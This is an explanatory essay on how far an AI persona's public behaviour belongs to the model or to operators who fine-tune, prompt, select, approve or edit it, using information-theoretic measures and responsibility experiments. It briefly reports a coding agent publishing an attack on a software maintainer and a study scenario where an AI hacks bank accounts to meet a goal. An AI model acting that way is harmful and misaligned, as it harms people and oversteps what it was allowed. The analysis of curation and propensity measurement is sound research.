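# How Much of an AI Persona's Behaviour Is the Model's When People Select, Approve or Edit It

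## Where people enter an AI persona's behaviour

An AI persona is a named character under which an AI model's output appears in public, such as an account that tells jokes on social media, a member of a forum or a contributor to a software project. Often a person, the operator, sets up the persona, writes its character and sometimes also picks, approves or rewrites what the public sees, though many personas appear to run by themselves. Three cases led to public argument about the operator's role: Truth Terminal, an account on X whose posts fed a cryptocurrency craze; MJ Rathbun, a coding agent that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer; and Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. In each case, people drew conclusions about what AI systems do unsupervised without knowing how much supervision there had been.

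### The parts of the system

The model at the centre of an AI persona is a trained neural network that produces text or actions from its input and does nothing between calls. Its character comes largely from a persona file, about a page of written instructions. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, this file is called SOUL.md, and the software adds its text to the model's input in every normal session. An operator who never opens the file still gets a character from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and includes an instruction to have opinions. In that case, a stranger wrote part of the persona.

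The agent software wakes the model, feeds it the files and carries out the actions it outputs, such as posting or running code. It also keeps memory files, which the model writes and later reads. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the whole set of files as a scaffold that gives a language model a lasting identity. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation, a timer wakes the model every thirty minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins) by sending it a standard message, with instructions to read the checklist file if it exists, follow it strictly, and answer with a set code word if nothing needs attention. The operator can change the interval, rewrite the message or trigger a wake-up by hand.

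The audience comes last and sees a post, a name and a time. Looking harder may not help them tell a person's work from an AI's. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (2026), viewers watched short clips of a humanoid robot controlled by either a person or an AI, and their ratings for the two differed by 0.34 points on a scale from −10 to 10. That study was preliminary and involved a robot, but a text account offers even fewer clues because it has no gestures or speech timing.

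### Seven points of entry

In an invented example, an AI persona called Pilchard posts on a forum, "They switch me off at night. I have started to mind." Readers share the post as a sign that an AI resents being shut down, but the persona's operator had seven chances to shape it.

People first influenced Pilchard's behaviour through the choice of fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Pilchard's operator chose a few hundred conversations, many of them from old science-fiction forums where machines talk about the off switch. Nobody wrote the sentence about the night at this stage, but the operator's choice made it more likely.

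The operator then wrote the persona file, with the line "You have moods and you don't hide them." OpenClaw lists tone, opinions, humour and bluntness among the things that belong in such a file, and the effect can be large. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Among the agents that differed only in SOUL.md, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words to 261. But the default template invites the model to update the file as it goes along, so the model might have written the line about moods. Wilson and colleagues prevented this in their experiment by withholding write access to the file.

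Prompting is the third point where people enter. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum from vague guidance ("be helpful") to dictating the exact text, the community to post it in and the hour to post it. Pilchard's operator typed "post something about your day", which is near the vague end. If the instruction had been "write two sentences about minding the off switch", the model would have contributed little beyond the phrasing.

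The operator asked for twenty drafts and picked one. Selection adds no words, but it can matter more than anything else on this list. Suppose the model mentions the off switch in one draft out of twenty on average. The chance that at least one of twenty drafts mentions it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so an operator who wants such a draft can usually find one. Readers never see the other nineteen drafts, which are about seaweed and the weather.

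Approval applies to one proposed action at a time. When the software requested permission to publish, the operator agreed, having refused two posts about the weather earlier that week. An operator who approves every request does no filtering. The model can also influence whether the operator is asked. The default template contains the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally", while OpenClaw's default operating rules let an agent commit and push its own changes to a code repository without asking.

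The operator also edited the post before publishing it. The draft had read "They switch me off at night. I do not mind." The operator replaced two words with three, which reversed the meaning of the post but left most of the text as the model produced it.

When replies came in, the operator answered some of them by hand under Pilchard's name. At this seventh point, the model contributes only its reputation. This also happens on real platforms. The science writer Joelle Renstrom reports in WBUR's *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t* that some people got round Moltbook's bots-only rule and posted directly.

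A reader can see the same two sentences whichever of these histories produced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this the agent attribution problem. They conjecture that for any post an agent produced without direction, some private instruction would have yielded the same text at the same time, so a reader cannot tell from the post alone which happened. They support this with an argument by construction, and it holds only for an observer without access to the configuration. Drafts, prompts and logs would resolve much of the uncertainty.

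### Cause, author and responsible party

People who argue about a post like Pilchard's are often asking different questions: what caused it, who wrote it, and who should be held responsible for it.

Lawyers commonly test for cause by removing a factor and asking whether the outcome would still have occurred. Pilchard's post would not have appeared if any one of the model, the timer, the selection or the edit had been missing, so the test counts all four as causes. People tend to pick one anyway. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts to do it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. A different group, told that the user had ordered the hacking, rated the user at 82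 and the AI at 62, even though their estimates of whether the loss would have happened without each party did not differ.

Carro and Lagnado also retold the story in which the user sets only the goal, this time describing the machine as two components, a language model and an agentic tool. The user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. If readers treat personas the same way, they may see an operator as less of a cause merely because somebody has described the software in more detail.

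Under the policy in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements. A person can meet this test by creatively arranging or modifying the output, but not merely by supplying a prompt. On the Office's reasoning, someone who reruns a prompt until they get a good result has accepted the machine's expression, not authored it. Pilchard's operator may therefore have been the decisive cause of the post by selecting it, yet not be its author. The model cannot be an author under American copyright law either, so the post may have no legal author.

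Someone can be held responsible for words they neither wrote nor read. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court issued a preliminary injunction over a post by the chatbot account @grok on X, which made a claim about an association's state funding that the court treated as untrue. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* names the parties as the campaign group Campact and the AI company xAI. The court accepted that an AI writes the account's posts but held that the operator had made the statements its own by presenting them on its account. The court's reasoning did not depend on whether an employee had read the post first. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports a similar ruling from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which rejected a medical practice's defence that its website chatbot was a third party.

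Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A court can therefore accept that the model produced a defamatory post unprompted and still find the operator liable.

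### The model's behaviour as a counterfactual

Liability rules do not show what a model tends to do, so a counterfactual definition works better for that purpose. It defines the model's behaviour as what the same model would do, and how often, in the same setting without a curator, meaning anyone who selects, approves or edits drafts before publication. Frequency is essential because a large language model can produce almost any sentence, so producing one once is little evidence of what the model tends to do.

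Write p for the model's propensity, the share of its unfiltered drafts that mention, say, the off switch. If the operator approves a fraction a of those drafts and a fraction b of all others, then the share of such posts in the public feed is

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If 5 per cent of a model's drafts mention the off switch, and the operator approves all of those and one in ten of the rest, about 34 per cent of the published posts will mention it. When the operator approves both kinds of draft at the same rate, the feed shows the model's true rate. Readers who want to know the model's rate see only the feed's, and the gap between them depends on the two approval rates, which only the operator is in a position to know.

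The definition also has to specify what counts as "the same setting", which is difficult when a model has a persona file. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behavior", yet it uses system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, to push a model up and down the scale of each trait. A persona file affects behaviour in the same way. Removing the curator but keeping the file shows what Pilchard would post without human intervention, which is what a forum moderator needs to know. Removing the file as well comes closer to showing what the model does by default, which is probably more useful to a developer deciding whether to retrain it.

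How much the two differ depends on what one measures. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), five agents ran for thirty hours in a simulated island world without their SOUL.md and with a reduced system prompt, and their range of activities showed no clear difference. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters on an identical build. When asked about a friend's weak novel, they sounded unmistakably different but gave similar advice. Together with the lengths Wilson and colleagues recorded, these results suggest that the file changes manner more than substance, though five agents and a handful of prompts are weak evidence for a general rule.

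Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, come nearest to giving a single percentage for the model's part. They simulated social networks, rotated personas among different models, and measured how many comments each agent's posts received. With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2 per cent of the variance in comments and the persona 8.6; with four models, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6. These shares depend on the mixture of models and personas, just as heritability estimates depend on the population studied, and they cannot be applied to a single post by one account.

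The operator's influence is harder to isolate after fine-tuning, because there is no persona file to remove. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a sensible rule that patterns which persist when prompts and roles change point to the underlying system, while patterns that shift point to its configuration. Pilchard's talk of the off switch would persist under a new persona file and a new prompt, and the rule would correctly trace it to the trained network. But the operator put it there by choosing the conversations used for fine-tuning. Finding the operator's part would require running the model as it was before fine-tuning, and that model also reflects its developer's choice of training data. Every version of the model reflects human choices, so a claim about what it did "by itself" has to name the version used for comparison.

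Memory also makes it harder to tell how much of a persona's behaviour is the model's. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world in which one agent had a strongly authoritarian persona. Ordinary agents that received its memories but kept their own personas moved part of the way towards it on personality tests. An operator's early interventions can persist in the same way, through notes the model reads back long after the operator has stopped intervening.

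### Two ways to get it wrong

Over-attribution is crediting or blaming the model for what a person chose. The readers who took Pilchard's post as evidence of resentment made this mistake, since the resentment came from the operator's edit. Under-attribution is crediting or blaming a person for what the model did unprompted. Renstrom comes close to this in arguing that a Moltbook bot's posts are not autonomous because the bot had no inclination to write them "without human urging". People do register the bots, and many direct them. But OpenClaw's default wake-up message names no topic, so if a model starts a quarrel after receiving it, the operator's urging explains why the model was running but not why it quarrelled.

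People can make both errors about the same post. Suppose somebody obtains Pilchard's logs, finds the edit and declares the whole post a fake. They would correct the readers' mistake about the minding but be wrong about the rest, because the model mentioned the off switch in its draft without being asked to, and its training data had made that subject more likely.

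## Measuring the human share with information theory

Pilchard's operator wrote a persona file, picked one draft out of twenty, refused two posts about the weather and replaced two words. Comparing such different interventions requires a common unit. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, provides the bit. Several people have used it to measure the human share of an AI output, meaning the part that traces to people. The method suits selection and approval especially well, because neither leaves any of the operator's words in the text.

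### Bits in a choice

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among four equally likely options takes two such choices (first a pair, then one of the pair), so it carries 2 bits. Picking one of k drafts carries at most log₂ k bits. A pick from twenty drafts, like the one Pilchard's operator made, carries at most 4.3 bits.

The figure is a maximum because the options are seldom equally likely. If the operator picks draft i with probability pᵢ, the average information per pick is

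H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An operator who always posts the first draft contributes zero bits by selecting, however many drafts there are. One who picks the first of four drafts 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent, contributes 1.36 bits per pick.

Approval is a choice between two options, so it carries at most 1 bit on average, and usually much less. Suppose an operator approves 97 per cent of proposed actions. Each yes is predictable, so it carries only 0.04 bits, while each no carries about 5. The average is 0.19 bits, so a hundred approval decisions carry about as much information as ten choices, each among four equally likely drafts.

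An operator's choices can carry much more information when the model writes in stages. If the operator picks one of four versions of the first passage, has the model continue from it, and repeats this for fifty rounds, the operator reads 200 passages and the choices carry up to 100 bits. Picking one of 200 finished texts would carry at most 7.6 bits. The staged method can carry more because each pick determines the text the model continues from, so fifty rounds allow about 10³⁰ different paths.

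### How far selection moves the output

If an operator chose among four drafts by rolling a four-sided die, each choice would carry the full 2 bits, but over time the feed would have the same mix of posts as the model's unfiltered output. A different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much selection changed the output. It is based on the ratio of each published output's probability with selection to its probability without selection. The divergence is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over everything published. For the operator with the die, the ratio is always 1, so the divergence is zero.

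The standard case is best-of-n selection, in which the operator draws n independent drafts and always publishes the one that ranks highest by some criterion. The divergence then obeys

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 4, the bound is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits.

The formula follows from ranking the drafts. Each possible draft has a position u between 0 and 1, so that a draft at 0.9 beats 90 per cent of what the model writes. Unfiltered drafts are spread evenly over these positions, so their density is 1 everywhere. The best of n drafts falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of the two densities, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over best-of-n drafts. That average is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln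 u, which is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The same argument explains why a best-of-4 pick can carry 2 bits but move the output by only 0.92 bits. Selection makes a draft four times as likely only at the very top of the ranking, and a draft at the median becomes half as likely as before. The remaining 1.08 bits are the information that the three rejected drafts all ranked below the winner, and readers of the feed never see those drafts.

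Many papers on language models treated the formula as an equality until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the selector prefers. With twenty drafts the formula gives 2.95 bits, but the true shift is just under 1 bit. The shift can't exceed 1 bit with any number of drafts, because the model already produced the preferred output half the time.

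For ordinary posts, the bound is close to exact. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the bound and the true value is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats if no single output has a probability above δ. If the model's most likely output has a probability of one in a million, the true value for best-of-4 selection is at most 0.000024 nats below the bound. The bound is less accurate for a persona that answers "OK" half the time, which is much closer to the counterexample.

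*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that also covers selectors who give several drafts the same score, and extends the bound to other measures of distance. One of these, total variation, is the largest change in probability that selection can cause for any kind of output. For best-of-4 it is 47 percentage points, reached when a kind of post makes up 37 per cent of the drafts and 84 per cent of the feed.

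Few operators apply one criterion with perfect consistency. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* derives KL bounds for a "soft" version of best-of-n, in which the selector favours better drafts but doesn't always take the top one. Choosing by die roll is the softest case, and most people who pick posts by feel probably fall between that and strict best-of-n.

Repeated picks add up here too. Fifty successive best-of-4 choices can move the distribution of whole texts by at most 46 bits, just under half the 100 bits that the picks can carry. Approval usually moves it far less. An operator who refuses the worst 3 per cent of proposed actions makes each of the others 1/0.97 times as likely, a shift of 0.04 bits. The shift is this small even if the refused actions included every dangerous one the model proposed, because the KL divergence averages over the approved actions.

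### Rare behaviour in a curated feed

Selection can change the apparent rate of a rare behaviour a great deal. Suppose that one draft in a thousand from some model is alarming, and that the operator posts the most alarming of every ten drafts. As with Pilchard's twenty drafts, one such draft in the batch is enough, so the share of alarming posts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996.

About 1 per cent of the feed is alarming, ten times the model's propensity.

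| Share of drafts that are alarming | Feed, most alarming of 4 | Feed, most alarming of 10 | Feed, most alarming of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | over 99.9% |

For rare behaviour, the inflation is close to n-fold. It shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common, since a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Weaker selection also inflates the rate less. If the behaviour appears in one draft in a thousand, an operator who posts the most alarming of ten drafts half the time, and a random one otherwise, would show readers a rate of about 0.55 per cent.

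A bit count barely reflects any of this. The best-of-10 bound is 2.02 bits for the output as a whole, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 bits for the split between alarming and harmless posts, where selection raised the alarming share from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Someone who saw only the smaller figure might conclude that the operator had negligible influence, although nine-tenths of the alarming posts in the feed are there because of the operator's selection.

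The opposite policy hides behaviour just as effectively. If the operator posts the least alarming of ten drafts, an alarming post appears only when all ten are alarming. A model that writes alarming drafts half the time would then produce about one alarming post in a thousand. Readers would see alarming posts at a rate of 1 per cent in the first feed and 0.1 per cent in the second, although the second model would be 500 times as prone to alarming output as the first.

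A reader who knows both n and the selection rule can correct for the distortion. If an operator posts the most alarming of every n outputs, and a fraction q of the posts are alarming, the model's propensity to produce an alarming output is 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n). Operators seldom publish either n or the rule. Someone who posted an early forum interview with GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, disclosed only when asked that the answers were often the best of several. One reader felt misled because the selection had hidden the model's inability to stay coherent over a long text.

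Another forum reader proposed a way to measure the writer's influence in bits. At each step, the writer splits the model's possible continuations into two halves of equal probability, then either chooses a half, which counts as 1 bit, or flips a coin, which counts as 0. If the total is b bits, the writer's steering made the text 2ᵇ times likelier than it would have been from the model alone, so a total of 3 bits means eight times likelier. The method is laborious, but readers would learn much more from the total than from the word "curated".

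### Two attempts at accounting

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the essayist Gwern counts, item by item, how much information the maker of a single image contributed to it. The image is an illustration of an eye in a jar, made with the image generator Midjourney for the error page of Gwern's website.

| Human contribution | Gwern's ceiling, in bits |
|---|---|
| More than 9,000 earlier ratings that tuned the generator to Gwern's taste | 13 |
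| A style reference found on Twitter | 9 |
| A text prompt of about 40 characters | 20 |
| Five to ten rounds of picking one image out of four | 20 |
| Erasing and regenerating about a ninth of the image | 2.1 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

On the same scale, a careless blog illustration, the first image returned for a prompt of one to three words, scores under 10 bits. Gwern's image contains about six times as much information from its maker, and Gwern guesses that it took about a hundred times the effort. Much of that effort went into rejecting images with obvious defects, such as mangled hands, which almost anyone would have rejected. A better generator would have made those rejections unnecessary and lowered the count, even if the final picture were just as close to what Gwern wanted.

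Gwern calls all the figures upper bounds, which is reasonable for the prompt and the picks but doubtful for the first row. The logarithm of 9,000 is the information in choosing one item out of 9,000, whereas 9,000 either-or ratings could carry thousands of bits. Nobody can tell from the count how many of those bits affected this image. Pilchard's fine-tuning data poses the same problem, since the operator chose a few hundred conversations once and they have influenced every post since.

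The pseudonymous researcher janus makes a much larger claim for selection. code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to continue text, produced "Language Ex Machina", a long essay about language models, from a prompt of one heading and a quotation mark. janus picked the continuations and made occasional small edits. According to janus, the content is still janus's own, even though nearly all of the words came from the model. janus says that most of the ideas were ones janus already held, or were too close to them for coincidence, and that janus had never told the model about them.

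janus describes the technique in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, an essay that argues for using language models to extend human thinking instead of replacing it. At each branch point janus generates a batch of continuations, explores one of them further, and chooses the next branch point, usually no more than a paragraph later. The batches average fewer than five drafts but sometimes exceed a hundred. A program called Loom, which janus built for the purpose, stores the results as a tree. janus reports being able to fix any feature of a text this way, but only so many features at once, which is what one would expect if each pick carries a limited number of bits.

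Suppose a 5,000-word essay had sixty branch points with five drafts at each. Choosing among the drafts would supply at most 139 bits. Gwern allows under half a bit per character for short prompts, and at that rate the essay's 30,000 characters would hold about 15,000 bits, so selection would account for roughly 1 per cent. janus could accept that figure and still maintain the claim, because that 1 per cent might have settled which ideas the essay pursued, leaving the phrasing, imagery and invented references to the model. But the figure would be the same for a curator who had chosen passages for their rhythm and left the ideas to the model.

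janus's own testimony points both ways. One passage that impressed janus was a model-written manual for an imaginary "Loom of Time", which described the interface janus had been wanting. janus credits the bits of selection for bringing the story to that subject, but says that the idea of presenting it as a manual came from the model. The subject and the form of a single passage thus had different origins, and a total for the essay would hide that.

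The essay's readers disagreed about whether the result was worth reading. One admirer concluded that the human curator was still the main source of the art, because a person had chosen the subject and which passages to continue, and janus agreed. A critic answered that curated babble is still babble, citing dead links and an invented quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman, and later added that pruning works only when the babble contains something worth finding. janus replied that the text makes sense to receptive readers, and that several people had called it one of the most profound things they had read.

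The critic is clearly right that selection can only choose from what the model generates. If none of the drafts contains a real Feynman quotation, choosing among them won't produce one. But this doesn't count against janus's claim about the ideas, since a model that produces many ideas can produce some that its curator already had. Testing the claim would require examining the rejected branches. If they moved on to other subjects, janus's picks determined what the essay was about, but if most of them developed the same ideas, the model would have written much the same essay with someone else choosing.

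### A ratio for what the person typed

Counting picks requires a record of the picks. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from the text that the person gave the model and the text that came out. Write x for the human input and y for the output. The information in the output is I(y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would write y with no input at all. The part that remains surprising once the input is known is I(y|x) = −log p(y|x). The difference between them is what the input accounts for, written I(x; y), and the human contribution is its share of the whole:

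φ = I(x; y) / I(y) = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y).

If a model would write a certain post with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ unprompted and 2⁻²⁵ after reading the operator's instruction, the instruction accounts for 75 of the post's 100 bits, so φ is 0.75. An instruction to repeat a dictated text word for word gives a φ near 1.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on 2,000 each of news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models polish the full text, write a new one from a summary, write one from the title alone and, except for poems, write one from a subject of a few words. Each step gives the model less human material, and φ fell at each step for every kind of text. It also fell in this order when they computed the probabilities with a different model from the one that wrote the text, which matters because many commercial systems do not reveal their probabilities.

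They then compared φ with human judgement. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of inputs and outputs and chose the member of each pair with the higher human contribution. The majority agreed with φ in 95.93 per cent of cases. Two features of the design make this agreement less impressive. φ differed by more than 0.1 within every pair, which excluded the close calls, and most of the disagreements came from pairs with a difference below 0.2. The instructions also told annotators to judge the information from the human input relative to the total information in the output, which is the definition of φ in words. The result shows that people can apply the definition by eye and get the same ranking. The experiment did not test whether they would have used that definition unprompted.

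For an AI persona, the main difficulty is that φ leaves out the person's choice among drafts. The formula uses the input, the output and the model's probabilities, but has no term for rejected drafts. Suppose Pilchard's operator types "post something about your day" and gets a typical draft that holds 100 bits, 70 of them still surprising given the instruction. Its φ is 0.30. The operator rejects it along with eighteen others and publishes a stranger one, which holds 110 bits, 90 of them surprising given the instruction, so its φ is 0.18. The operator did more, but the measured human contribution fell because the formula counts all the strangeness as the model's.

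One could also count the information in the person's choice of draft. Choosing one draft out of twenty carries at most 4.3 bits, which raises the score from 0.18 to 0.22, still lower than the score for publishing the first draft unread.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, has a similar effect. Xie and colleagues found that φ generally falls as temperature rises, with the human input unchanged. They regard this as correct behaviour, since a more random output depends less on the input, and for their purpose it is. But an operator who turns up the temperature to get odder drafts to pick from would lower φ twice, first by changing the setting and then by picking a draft.

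They also offer a version for when the input is unknown. Any text could have come from a request to repeat it, so they cannot determine the actual human contribution from the output alone. Instead, they estimate the smallest contribution that could plausibly have produced the text. They assume that a text from the model Llama-3, given its true input, holds no more than about 0.55 nats of surprise per token (a word or part of a word), and they attribute any surprise above that to a person. This estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87 per cent of the same pairs.

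Selection makes this version err in the other direction. If Pilchard's two drafts are each 100 tokens long, the assumption gives the model 79 bits for each. The estimated minimum is then 0.21 for the typical draft and 0.28 for the strange one. The full formula gives 0.18 for the strange draft, well below the supposed minimum. The estimate attributes the draft's oddness to something the operator typed, but the operator only waited for an unusual draft and published it.

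Human input is also harder to define for an agent than for a person polishing an abstract. The text that Pilchard's model receives includes the persona file, the standard wake-up message, other members' posts and the model's own notes. If x includes all of this, the operator gets credit for the model's notes. If x includes only what the operator typed, the rest has to count as part of the model. Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, so φ would not count the conversations that Pilchard's operator chose.

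Xie and colleagues acknowledge much of this, warning that editing, selecting and compiling may be significant creative input, and that informational contribution is not the same as creativity or originality. Their measure works well for the narrower purpose of estimating how much of a text one could have predicted from the prompt. That would help a school find out whether a student supplied an essay's substance or only its title, but it is less useful for finding out whether an AI persona complained about its off switch unprompted.

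### Information that belongs to neither side

Even a perfect record of every prompt, pick and edit might not yield a percentage for the human. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that a human H and an AI system A carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red(H, A; Y) + Syn(H, A; Y).

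The first two terms are the information that only the human provides and the information that only the AI provides. Redundant information is available from either one, and synergistic information only from both together.

Pilchard's edit can illustrate the last kind. Suppose each of the model's drafts is equally likely to say that the persona minds being switched off or that it doesn't, and the operator reverses the meaning of half of them at random. Someone who sees only the draft, or knows only whether the operator reversed it, learns nothing about which view the published post will express. Someone who knows both can be certain. The outcome carries one bit of information, all of it synergistic, so dividing it into a human half and a model half would be arbitrary.

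Riedl and Rosas find signs of synergy in an earlier study by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI system. People improved with the AI's help even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they cannot simply have copied its answers. On the hardest questions, they went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with the AI 31 to 38 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 19 per cent on the easiest. Riedl and Rosas conclude that part of the gain came only from combining the person and the AI.

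Under their definition, knowledge that a person expresses only in response to the AI's output counts as synergistic information and not as the person's own. "Language Ex Machina" seems to be such a case, since janus recognised in the drafts ideas that janus had not yet written down. Under the decomposition, those ideas would belong to the pair. Janus might dispute that, and an ordinary reader might well credit the ideas to janus, just as a novelist keeps the credit for a plot inspired by a chance remark.

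The method also has practical limits. Two sources give three equations for four unknowns, so an analyst has to choose a definition of redundancy first. A common one takes the smaller of the amounts of information each source carries alone, but there are several others, some of which rest on incompatible requirements. The number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition is infeasible with six or more sources, and Pilchard's operator had seven points of entry, not counting the model. The quantities are also averages over many outcomes, whereas arguments about AI personas are often about a single post.

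### Whether the bits mattered

Two choices can carry the same amount of information but have very different effects on the outcome. Suppose Pilchard's operator picks one of four drafts, a choice that carries up to 2 bits whatever the drafts say. If only one draft mentions the off switch, the pick decides whether the forum spends the evening discussing machine resentment. If all four mention it, the discussion happens anyway, and the pick decides only which sentence about the off switch people read.

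A choice can carry no information and still be necessary. An operator who approves every request is perfectly predictable, so each approval carries zero bits. But if the software publishes nothing without approval, the usual legal test would count each approval as a cause of the post, because the post would not exist without it. Information theory measures how much an outcome varies with a person's choices, so it does not count a contribution that never varies.

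Defining the outcome more narrowly helps with part of this. An investigator who cares only whether a post mentions the off switch can ignore the bits that went into tone or spelling. The remaining number still needs care, because a choice that greatly affects a rare event adds few bits on average, as with the tenfold inflation that came to 0.02 bits. The investigator would do better to ask what would have appeared without the choice. For a pick from four drafts, that means reading the three the operator rejected, but the forum never receives them and the operator is free to delete them.

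## Experiments that separate the person's part from the machine's

An experimenter can keep the drafts that a forum's readers never see, control what the person and the machine each know, and repeat the task without one of them. Most such experiments study warning systems, assisted typing or writing with a chatbot, but the methods also apply to AI personas.

### Responsibility as a share of uncertainty

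A person who has the last word over an automated system may still contribute very little to what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, put a number on the person's contribution:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the outcome, such as whether a weapon fires or a post appears. Y is everything the automation contributes: the data it collects, its analysis and the action it selects. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, meaning the average information it carries in bits, and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the person. The ratio is 0 if the automation's part fully determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing that part doesn't help predict the outcome. Despite its name, the measure concerns causal contribution, not blame.

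Suppose Pilchard's software labels half of all drafts "post" and the other half "hold", and the operator follows the label nine times out of ten.

| | Operator publishes | Operator holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Label "post" | 45% | 5% |
| Label "hold" | 5% | 45% |

The operator publishes half of the drafts, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the label is uncertain only about whether the operator disagrees with it, which happens one time in ten, and that uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The operator's responsibility is therefore 0.47, far more than most people would guess from a 10% disagreement rate. It falls to 0.08 if the operator disagrees once in a hundred times, and to 0 if the operator never does.

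The calculation assumes that the system is stationary, meaning its probabilities stay the same over time, and ergodic, meaning a long enough record of one system reveals those probabilities. An operator who reads carefully in the first week and approves everything by the fourth violates the first assumption. In such cases, Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals to see whether it settles.

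The score is also an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer discuss an older formula for single events, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make a person's action decisive. Pilchard's model and operator were both decisive for the post about the off switch, so N is 0 for each and both score 1. Douer and Meyer set this formula aside because it applies to one outcome that is already known, whereas a system's designer needs to know what the person will contribute on average.

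They applied their own measure to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling them apart, and both weigh mistakes the same way, a perfectly rational operator's responsibility is below 20 per cent. The score is the same whether the weapon needs the operator's approval or fires unless the operator objects, provided the operator makes the same decisions. The model leaves out time, so it doesn't capture how much the two arrangements differ in practice if the operator is asleep.

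ResQu has a more serious problem with curated personas. Y includes the drafts, because the automation wrote them. If an operator always publishes the most alarming of ten drafts, anyone who has the drafts and knows this habit can predict the choice exactly, so H(Z | Y) and the operator's responsibility are both 0. Yet the operator's choices made alarming posts ten times as common. An operator who tosses a coin to decide whether each draft appears gets the full score of 1 for that decision.

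The measure makes more sense in its original setting, where an operator who looks at a possible target through binoculars has evidence that the machine lacks. The unpredictable part of the operator's decisions reflects that evidence. A curator often has only a taste and no separate evidence, and a consistent taste leaves no uncertainty to measure. An experimenter can detect the effect of that taste only by changing or removing the curator.

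### Predicted, measured and self-rated shares

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a simulated factory. They judged from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A small square turned red or green to show an automated system's verdict.

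The weak system classified about 69 per cent of the items correctly and the strong one about 87 per cent. The experimenters adjusted the overlap in lengths so that half the students had the same ability as the weak system and the other half had the same ability as the strong one. Each student made 100 decisions with each system, the first 50 for practice. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

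A second experiment gave thirty more students the harder version of the task and two strong systems. The experimenters had set one system to flag nearly every defect, which meant it also flagged 65 per cent of the intact items.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
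| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
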